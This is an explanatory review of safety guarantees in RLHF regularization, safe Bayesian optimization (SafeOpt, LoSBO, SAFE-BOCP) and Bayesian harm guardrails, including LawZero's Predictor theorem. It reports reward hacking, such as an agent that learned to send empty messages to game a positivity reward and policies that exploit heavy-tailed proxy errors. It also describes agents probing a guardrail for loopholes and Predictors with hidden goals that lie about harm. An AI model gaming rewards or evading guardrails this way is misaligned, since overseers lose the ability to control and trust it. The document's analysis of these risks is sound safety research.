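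Some of this gap arises because the language model's program penalised χ² itself instead of its square root. The two penalties have the same slope when the coefficient on χ² is λ/(2√χ²). At a correlation of 0.9, the tuned value of 0.0008 would match the theorem if χ² were about 47,000. The theorem might therefore still support the tuned value, but checking this requires knowing χ² during training.

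A cautious coefficient did not always protect the agent either. At λ = σ, which is large enough for any positive correlation, an exact solution cannot do worse than the base policy. Yet the insulin program's median true reward at that setting was −113.3, against the base policy's −72.6. The program estimates χ² with a second network, clips the result and trains with PPO, and the theorem covers none of these steps.

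Too small a coefficient was much worse. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best value gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues could find the best value because they had the true reward. A developer who has only the proxy cannot tune λ this way and would have to rely on the formula or pay people to judge each trained model.

For the language model, the main advantage of the χ² penalty was its tolerance of bad tuning rather than its best score. It improved on the base model at every coefficient tried, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs produced answers that won only 12% of comparisons with the base model's. The worst χ² run won 52%.

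### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues asked when a small KL can allow a very high proxy reward without any real improvement. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and the answer depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has light ones.

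They proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. The policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the starting model, for t of at least 1, so that the average reward is 1.5. The table shows two policies that raise the average to about 16.5:

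| | Rewards above 1,000 | Rewards above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such answers | 1% | 0.001% |
| KL | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| χ² | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Largest ratio | 10 million | 10 trillion |

The more extreme policy has a KL about 500 times smaller, even though its χ² and its largest ratio are far larger. A developer judging by the KL would think this policy was safer. A limit on every ratio prevents this. If rewards are non-negative, the quantilizer's inequality applies to them as well as costs, so the average reward can rise by at most a factor of 1/q.

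Users of such a model would see almost no change. If the true value has light tails, a KL near zero also keeps the average true value near the starting model's. All the apparent improvement is then error. This result is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A ratio limit doesn't guarantee real improvement either. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, a weak enough KL penalty can make the true value as high as one likes, provided it has no upper limit.

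They then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and, for the larger model, 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If a chatbot used the best such text in 1% of its answers, its KL would rise by 13.35 nats and its average reward by less than 0.03. That is a poor exploit, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the search could easily have missed a better one.

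So heavy tails probably don't explain why human-feedback training goes wrong today. In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the true reward rose and then fell as training continued, and answer quality also fell in the DPPO experiment with a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value, but is large only for mediocre answers, so selecting for a very high proxy reward selects mediocre answers.

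A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out heavy tails. But limiting a reward can also do harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading program whose reward stopped at a fixed minimum would treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

### Staying close to an imitation

All these limits compare the new model with the starting model. The starting model imitates human writing and may do things the people it imitates would never do. Cohen and colleagues showed that a small KL from the imitation doesn't imply a small KL from the people.

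Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL from the people to the imitation can be just 0.001 nats, so the imitation seems very accurate. Training can then make the action certain with a KL of only 6.9 nats from the trained policy to the imitation, even though the KL from the trained policy to the people is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because its bound is a multiple of the imitation's expected cost, not the people's.

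Cohen and colleagues proved that more data hardly helps an idealised imitator with this problem. Their imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program that describes people well has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward at any cost. The imitator can't rule the variant out from its data, because the event hasn't occurred. If the variant needs 20 extra bits of code, it gets about a millionth of the original's weight, and switching to its behaviour raises an agent's KL by at most 20 bits, or 14 nats. With more data, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly.

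No real language model works this way, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. The open model Mixtral played the student and was also the starting model. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because a small coefficient stopped mattering once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, and a large one kept the agent from learning anything. So they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation.

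With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. These usually led to empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. After those, the starting model itself predicted more of them, so continuing used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the starting model's to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

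Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitation but was further than that from the people being imitated. They also found that silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total KL budget. A lower KL per token therefore did not make the agent behave more normally, and they advise developers to track the total KL.

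Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people, so the guarantee applies to the behaviour that developers trust. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because nobody has an efficient way to compute such an imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible model that matters.

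## SafeOpt: the confidence multiplier set to two

A quantilizer relies on behaviour that people already trust. Safe Bayesian optimization also starts with a few settings known to be safe, but then extends this set one trial at a time. The best-known method, SafeOpt, has a proof that it will probably never try an unsafe setting. The proof depends on the value of a multiplier that controls how cautious the method is, and users usually replace that value with 2, 3 or 4. In a test with the multiplier at 2, about 4% of runs tried an unsafe setting, and 29% did on the worst of the 100 test functions.

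### Tuning by trial when no trial may fail

One early use of SafeOpt was in spinal therapy for injured rats, an example given in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022). Researchers wanted to find the pattern of electrical stimulation that would best restore activity in the leg muscles. They could judge a pattern only by trying it on a rat, and a bad one could set back the animal's recovery. Engineers have a similar problem when they tune the controller of a quadrotor drone or calibrate an engine.

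In the simplest version, an unknown function f gives the performance f(x) of each setting x, and a trial returns f(x) plus noise. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least h, a threshold the user chooses. The aim is to find the best setting in few trials without trying an unsafe one. Every trial has to satisfy the constraint, whereas in ordinary constrained optimization only the final answer does.

### How SafeOpt extends the safe set

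Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. SafeOpt estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the values of f at any group of settings as a draw from a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the values at two settings, which is usually high when the settings are close together. After some trials, the model gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and larger further away.

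SafeOpt then draws an error band around the estimate, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β is the multiplier. It also needs a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the lower edge of the band at each setting in the safe set, and subtract L times the distance to a new setting. If the result is still at least h, add the new setting to the safe set.
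2. Find the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best.
3. Find the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set if a trial there went well.
4. Among the settings from steps 2 and 3, try the one with the widest band, and update the model with the result.

Suppose h is 4, L is 10, and the lower edge at some safe setting is 4.8. Then every setting within a distance of 0.08 of that setting is also safe.

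Some popular versions of SafeOpt leave out L and accept any setting whose own lower confidence bound is above h. When Kim and colleagues compared versions with and without L on a simple function with one peak, those without L found better settings but ran more unsafe trials.

In both versions, no trial can be unsafe as long as f is above the lower edge of the confidence interval. If f is below it somewhere, SafeOpt may add an unsafe setting to the safe set and later try it.

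### The multiplier in the proof

Most analyses of SafeOpt and its relatives use a theorem that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017. With probability at least 1 − δ, f stays inside the band at every setting and after every trial if

β_t = ‖f‖ + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here R is an upper bound on the size of the noise. The information gain γ_{t−1} is the most that t − 1 trials could reveal about f, according to the model. The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of f in the kernel's function space (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS).

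The norm measures how large f is and how sharply it changes, relative to what is typical under the kernel. If the kernel gives every value a standard deviation of 1 before any trials, the norm is at least as large as the largest absolute value of f. Sharp changes raise it further. If f equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another, the norm can be as low as 1.4 when the kernel gives these two values a correlation of zero, but it is at least about 4.5 when the correlation is 0.9.

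The probability in the theorem comes only from the noise. The function is fixed, so the theorem has to hold for every function with that norm, including the least favourable one.

A multiplier of 2 has a much weaker justification. If f were a random draw from the model, its value at any one setting would be within two standard deviations of the estimate about 95% of the time. But SafeOpt relies on the band at many settings and after many trials, and the function that describes a patient or a drone is not a random draw from the model.

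The proved band is often too wide to use. Fiedler and colleagues tested functions with a norm of 10, for which β is always above 10, so the proved band is more than five times as wide as the band at β = 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then after one trial σ at the tested setting is also about 0.1, and at β = 10 the lower edge is about 1 below the estimate. SafeOpt can't add a new setting until the estimate exceeds the threshold by more than that, whereas at β = 2 a margin of 0.2 is enough.

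Computing the information gain exactly requires a search over every possible set of trials, so users must use an upper bound instead, which widens the band further.

Developers have therefore set β to a constant. Fiedler and colleagues cite published work that used β = 2 for tuning quadrotors, β = 3 for robot learning and β = 4 for a later robotics method. They know of no earlier implementation that used the value from the proof, and they infer from the 2015 paper that even the original SafeOpt experiments used some heuristic.

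### Failures that depend on the function

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and for each function they made 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. At β = 2, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

With an average of 2,727, the standard deviation could be at most about 4,450, and only if the band failed every time for some functions and never for the others. The actual standard deviation was close to this maximum, so whether the band failed depended mostly on the function and much less on the noise.

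The design of the test probably explains part of this pattern. All the measurements came from one quarter of the range, but the check covered all of it. Far from any measurement, the band at β = 2 runs from about −2 to 2, so a function that goes outside those limits there fails the check with every data set. SafeOpt uses the lower edge only inside its safe set, so many of these failures would not have led to an unsafe trial.

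They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with the threshold slightly below each function's average. At β = 2, an average of 395 of the 10,000 runs per function tried an unsafe setting. On the worst function, 2,862 runs did.

The table compares SafeOpt with a multiplier of two to two repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt uses a proved confidence band, which requires an upper limit on the norm, and its target failure rate was at most 1% of runs. LoSBO doesn't use the band to decide what is safe. The last column gives the value of the best setting found, on a scale where the threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

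| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
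| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

### A proved band that a program can compute

Real-β-SafeOpt replaces the information gain, which covers the worst possible set of trials, with a quantity the program computes from the trials it has made. Fiedler and colleagues derive this confidence band from results in a 2012 doctoral thesis, so the mathematics was available before SafeOpt existed.

With the correct norm limit, no run tried an unsafe setting. For each function, 10,000 runs without a failure put the true failure rate below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, against a target of 1%. The proved band is still over 30 times safer on these functions than the user asked for, but it also keeps three runs in ten from starting.

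The norm limit is the harder problem. Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm in their experiment because they had built the functions, but an engineer with a real machine does not know it. They reviewed the mathematics and found no way to derive an upper limit from the kind of knowledge engineers have. Formulas that use a function's values at a finite number of points generally give only lower limits on the norm. Choosing a very high limit doesn't work either, because 68% of runs never started when the limit was twice the true norm.

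A limit that is too low can be hard to detect. With the limit at 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average failure rate was 0.859%, within the 1% target, but the rate on the worst function was 13.38%. The theorem's 1% bound applies to every function, so someone who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the guarantee held.

The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues also found unsafe trials when the model assumed that correlations extended four times as far as they did. Many programs adjust the kernel during the run, which the theorem doesn't cover.

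*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) restates these results for control engineers, without new experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a limit on the norm.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the norm from data. They give statistical guarantees for the estimate, prove that the resulting method is safe, and report better safety and performance than existing methods in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. Such an estimate needs a further assumption about the function, because measurements alone cannot rule out a narrow dip between two tested settings.

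### A limit on steepness instead of the norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, needs only two numbers to guarantee safety: the Lipschitz constant L, which the original SafeOpt also uses, and an upper limit E on the size of the noise. If a trial at x returns y, then f(x) is at least y − E, and f at a distance d from x is at least y − E − Ld. LoSBO adds a setting to the safe set when y − E − Ld is at least h. For example, if h = 4, L = 10, E = 0.2 and the trial returns 5, every setting within 0.08 of x is safe.

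This argument is the whole proof and involves no probability. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting. The band still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad value of β can only slow the search. Fiedler and colleagues set β to 2. Here it really is a tuned hyperparameter, and users can change it even during a run without affecting safety.

Engineers can often estimate L and E from physical knowledge, a detailed simulation or a sensor's specification. But normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no value of E is strictly correct for it.

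The table's results for LoSBO also come from favorable conditions. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function by finding its steepest slope and adding 10%. Real-β-SafeOpt received the same L, and in the row with the correct limit it also received the true norm. The table therefore shows how LoSBO performs when its assumptions hold, but not how often it would fail with an engineer's estimate of L.

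L is also a maximum over all settings, so one steep region can make the method too cautious everywhere else. Kim and colleagues ran the original SafeOpt, with β = 2, on a function that is much steeper near the edges of its range than in the safe regions. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting points, and they suggest the large L was why. LoSBO uses L in a similar way, so the same could happen to it. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO will find good settings, and they suspect it fails to explore properly on some functions, though they saw no such failure in their experiments.

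### Promising a violation rate

All these methods aim for zero unsafe trials. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) allow some unsafe trials in return for a guarantee that needs no assumption about the function. The user chooses a violation rate α, and at most that share of the trials in a run will be unsafe.

SAFE-BOCP adjusts β after each trial using a counter of excess violations. The counter rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one, and β rises with the counter. When the counter reaches 1, β becomes infinite, so the safe set shrinks to the settings that were known to be safe at the start. The next trial is then certain to be safe, which limits the total number of violations.

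One of the experiments had 50 trials, a target of 30% and an update rate of 2. If the counter starts at 0, each unsafe trial adds about 1.45 and each safe one subtracts about 0.55. An unsafe first trial would therefore force the method back to a known safe setting for the second. After that second trial β would be 1.6, and after one more safe trial it would be 0.45. When the counter is at or below zero, β is zero, and the method accepts any setting whose estimate is above the threshold, with no margin. The method can be much less cautious than SafeOpt at β = 2, because it is allowed to use up its quota of violations.

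When safety measurements are noisy, the method also counts a trial as unsafe if the result is only slightly above the threshold. The limit on the violation rate then holds with a probability that the user chooses, provided the user knows how often large errors occur.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 20 trials and a target violation rate of 10%. With the correct kernel and a high enough norm limit, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials and reached about 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% and kept its violation rate below 10%. When the norm limit was too low or the kernel assumed too smooth a function, more than 10% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target.

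In a test with noisy measurements and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the target only when the noise was large. More noise makes β larger, which makes the method more conservative and reduces the effect of the wrong kernel.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues recommended films to users and counted a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. They had no way to calculate the norm of a user's rating function, so they set SafeOpt's norm limit to 3, following earlier work.

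A 10% violation rate may be acceptable for film recommendations, but in a drug trial it could harm one patient in ten. The guarantee also can't be made very strict in a short run, because one unsafe trial in 20 is already a 5% violation rate, and the counter reacts only after that trial has happened.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) goes further in accepting violations. Its method can treat a setting as safe when the upper edge of the band is above the threshold, because requiring the lower edge to be above it makes the search too slow when there are many variables to tune. Under the model, a setting at the boundary of the region this rule allows has less than a 50% chance of being safe.

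### The case for a constant

The theorems in Losalka and Scarlett's *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) require a valid band and a known limit on the norm, but all the experiments use β = 3. Losalka and Scarlett briefly defend this choice, saying that a constant is fairly common in the field because the theoretical values "tend to be overly cautious". Their method tried no unsafe settings in either of the two main experiments, one of which simulates a clinical trial of two drugs whose toxicity rises with the dose.

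The results in the table support part of this defence, because the proved band was far safer than its target and stopped many runs from starting. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with a constant has worked well on real robots. But Losalka and Scarlett repeated each experiment only five times. Five independent runs without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45% per run, and they give no information about other functions.

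Fiedler and colleagues reply that SafeOpt is meant for problems in which a single failure does serious harm, so there can be no tuning phase. A developer who finds a good β by trial and error has already run the unsafe trials the method was supposed to prevent. They suggest calling SafeOpt with a constant cautious rather than safe. Caution may be enough for a robot that can fall over without breaking, and Kim and colleagues allow for such cases with a safety budget, a fixed number of unsafe trials that the user will accept.

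A developer could tune β in a simulator or on similar machines, where failures do less damage. The developer would need 299 runs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of runs fail. Even then, the result might not hold on a new machine, because at β = 2 the failure rate was seven times higher on the worst function than on average.

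## A Bayesian guardrail: the most cautious plausible theory

SafeOpt relies on a single statistical model, and its guarantee fails if that model is wrong. Another approach considers many theories of the world at once and relies on the most cautious one that is still plausible given the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use this approach to design a guardrail, a run-time check that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. They prove that the guardrail will probably never underestimate the harm. But the proof requires a setting so strict that the guardrail blocks almost everything in their own test, and it doesn't cover looser settings.

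### Why not take the average

A theory here assigns probabilities to all the data the system might observe, and gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its theory gave those data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are called the posterior.

The obvious guardrail averages the theories' harm estimates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose theories with 95% of the weight give a 0.1% chance of harm, and one theory with the other 5% gives a 60% chance. The average is 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit allows the action, even though the risk is 60% if that one theory is true.

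Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority can outvote that person, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk is never below the right one. But with enough theories, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action, so the guardrail takes the highest estimate among only the plausible theories.

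### The plausible set

To build the plausible set, rank the theories by posterior weight, highest first. Theory i belongs to the set if

P(i | data) ≥ α · (total posterior of theory i and all theories ranked above it)

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Take four theories with posteriors of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. At α = 0.01 all four are plausible, at α = 0.05 the last one drops out, and at α = 0.5 only the first remains. The guardrail finds the highest harm estimate in the set and blocks the action if that estimate exceeds a limit C.

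Proposition 4.5 in the paper says how small α has to be. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory i), over all i in the plausible set

at every time and for every action. The data don't have to be independent, so the agent's own choices can affect what it observes. And because the bound covers all actions at once, an agent gains nothing by searching for an action that the guardrail misjudges.

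### Why the true theory stays in the set

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. W rises when the data are misleading. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and the two theories start with equal weights, so W is 2. Heads would lower the posterior of the true theory to 36% and raise W to 2.8, while tails would raise the posterior to 83% and lower W to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the average of W after the next toss is still 2.

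The same calculation works for any countable collection of theories and shows that W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative supermartingale reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k, however long it runs. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting.

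So the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the plausible set, because the total on the right-hand side of the rule never exceeds 1. If α is below a twentieth of the true theory's prior weight, the true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying in the set. As long as it stays, the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one.

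The limit on the posterior is close to the best possible. In the paper's example, the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under its rival, and the two theories make identical predictions from then on. So with probability δ, the true theory loses nearly all its weight after the first observation and never regains it.

### What the theorem requires in the test

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which the agent plays for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either 0 or 1. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1 for that arm, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

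If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, which simulates a conflict between reward and safety. The threshold is the average reward expected from the best arm, about 4.1. The machine then explodes on about 2% of pulls of an arm with an average reward of 2, and on about 45% of pulls of an arm with an average reward of 4.

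There are 1,024 possible vectors, and each counts as a theory with a prior weight of 1/1,024. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.000049. More generally, the theorem guarantees that the harm estimate is high enough with a probability of at least about 1 − 1,024α. This lower bound is negative once α exceeds 0.00098, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any larger α, which is then just a tuned hyperparameter.

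That value is also the largest α at which the guardrail's plausible set initially includes every theory. Because all the weights are equal before the first pull, the theory ranked nth is plausible only if n is at most 1/α. With equal prior weights, the theorem's guarantee therefore applies only if the guardrail initially rules out no theories.

One theory the guardrail must then keep is that every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with three features explodes on 13% of pulls. With a harm limit of 10%, only arms with two features or fewer can pass, and in about 57% of episodes every arm has more than two. The test stops when the guardrail rejects every arm, so those episodes end before the first pull, and the agent never gets the data that would rule out that theory.

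At α = 0.1, by contrast, the guardrail would start with only ten theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The true theory would be among them about 1% of the time.

### What happened in 10,000 episodes

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several values of the harm limit C. The first used the plausible set, with various values of α. The second averaged over the posterior. The third came from an earlier theorem in the paper, which needs no α but assumes independent data and holds only after some unknown number of observations. The fourth used the true theory, which a guardrail would not have in practice.

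With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guardrail from the earlier theorem was about as conservative. With α close to 1, the plausible-set guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. This test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the plausible set to plain averaging at settings loose enough to let the agent act.

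Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action rather than the risk of the whole episode. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of an explosion.

Another experiment measured how often the theorem's inequality held for an agent that chose arms at random and never had to stop. At larger values of α, it held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the harm.

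If ten theories and the true one are all drawn at random from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of the ten predicts at least as much harm as the true theory is at least 10/11, or 91%. The guardrail fails when the true theory predicts unusually high harm, which is when the guardrail is needed. If a developer tuned α so that the inequality held 91% of the time, the guardrail could still miss most of the dangerous actions.

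### What a neural network adds to the gap

In the test, a program could compute the exact posterior over all 1,024 theories and knew the prior weight of the true theory. Neither is possible for an AI system acting in the real world.

The prior weight matters most, because α must be even smaller than that weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian system called Scientist AI, gives more prior weight to theories with shorter descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, or about 12 characters of text, has a weight of around 10⁻³⁰. For δ = 0.05, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². A true theory of the real world would be far longer, and nobody knows its length.

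The true theory may also be missing. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two theories, one of which favours heads and the other tails by the same margin. The posterior swings between them forever, and each theory comes arbitrarily close to certainty again and again. If heads were harmful, a guardrail with any fixed α would at times use only the theory that favours tails, and would underestimate the risk.

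Data can't distinguish some theories. Suppose one theory defines harm as actual injury and another as an injury that the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the sensor theory starts with 20 times the weight and there are no other theories, the injury theory stays at 4.8%. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps the injury theory and can block even the first attempt to disable the sensors. At α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the injury theory permanently. An averaging guardrail keeps it but gives its prediction of harm a weight of only 4.8%. This is the best argument for using the maximum instead of the average, but a developer who raises α to let the agent do more can lose this protection.

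When the collection of theories is large, the program also has to search for the most cautious plausible one. An incomplete search can miss that theory and return a less cautious one, so its errors always make the harm estimate too low. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

Current language models are a doubtful source of posteriors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier findings that their probabilities break simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes measuring the error in a model's stated beliefs directly, as their KL divergence from the exact Bayesian answer.

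### An agent that looks for mistakes

The exact guardrail bounds the harm of every action at once, but a learned estimator does not. Suppose the estimator misses one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes harmful actions until one gets through, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. An agent trained to get its actions past the guardrail could learn where the errors are and need far fewer attempts. Agents trained to score highly on a reward model exploit its mistakes in the same way. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned "to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

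*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) shows how the required caution depends on the harmful action with the weakest warning. In its setting, an agent picks the action with the highest utility minus λ times an overseer's warning signal, and a safe default action is always available. If every harmful action's signal is at least κ above the default's, and no action beats the default by more than B in utility, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent all harm. With B = 10 and κ = 0.5, λ is 20. If the margin between the signals drops to 0.01 for just one harmful action, the formula requires a λ of 1,000, and if it drops to zero, no λ is guaranteed to work. A low average error in the warning signal doesn't help, because κ is the smallest margin for any harmful action.

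A more capable estimator would make fewer mistakes, but it invites another objection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves theorems about filters that screen prompts for a more powerful AI, and concludes that a Scientist AI in this role could not reliably block every harmful prompt. The paper also raises the question of why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail has to be as intelligent. One possible answer is that the guardrail only has to judge actions, not invent them, but this helps only if judging is easier.

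### LawZero's theorem is about a different quantity

In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that rejects an untrusted agent's proposed action if the action is likely to cause harm. The guardrail in LawZero's main theoretical result, published in July 2026, no longer searches for the most cautious plausible theory.

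*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, the Predictor, that learns to approximate the average over the posterior. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million, but allow one that raises a risk from 50% to 70%. The comparison assumes that withholding the answer is the safe option.

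Averaging is easier to compute, but it can again obscure a danger that only a minority theory predicts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues for keeping the worst case, because the average may be the wrong thing to optimise when the collection of theories may be wrong. It proposes that the agent choose the policy whose worst admissible result is best.

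The new theorem addresses the fear that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which would lie about harm to bring something about. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm too far, according to the exact posterior. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ K · R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and K is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra because it assumes that a finite K exists. The substantive part is the argument that R and K are both small, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly.

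They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the probability is that small almost entirely because the example treats the errors as independent. If a single misconception about mental illness caused all 10,000 errors, and 1% of Predictors had it, the probability would be 1%.

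They argue that K is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. The training data are fixed, and the Predictor improves its score only by matching the posterior more closely. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss, although it might favour them by accident.

The 2024 theorem limited harm under the true theory. The 2026 theorem measures harm by the posterior, so if the data are too sparse to reveal a hazard, a Predictor that overlooks it can still count as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this. They also exclude deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so the problem of an agent that searches for loopholes remains open.

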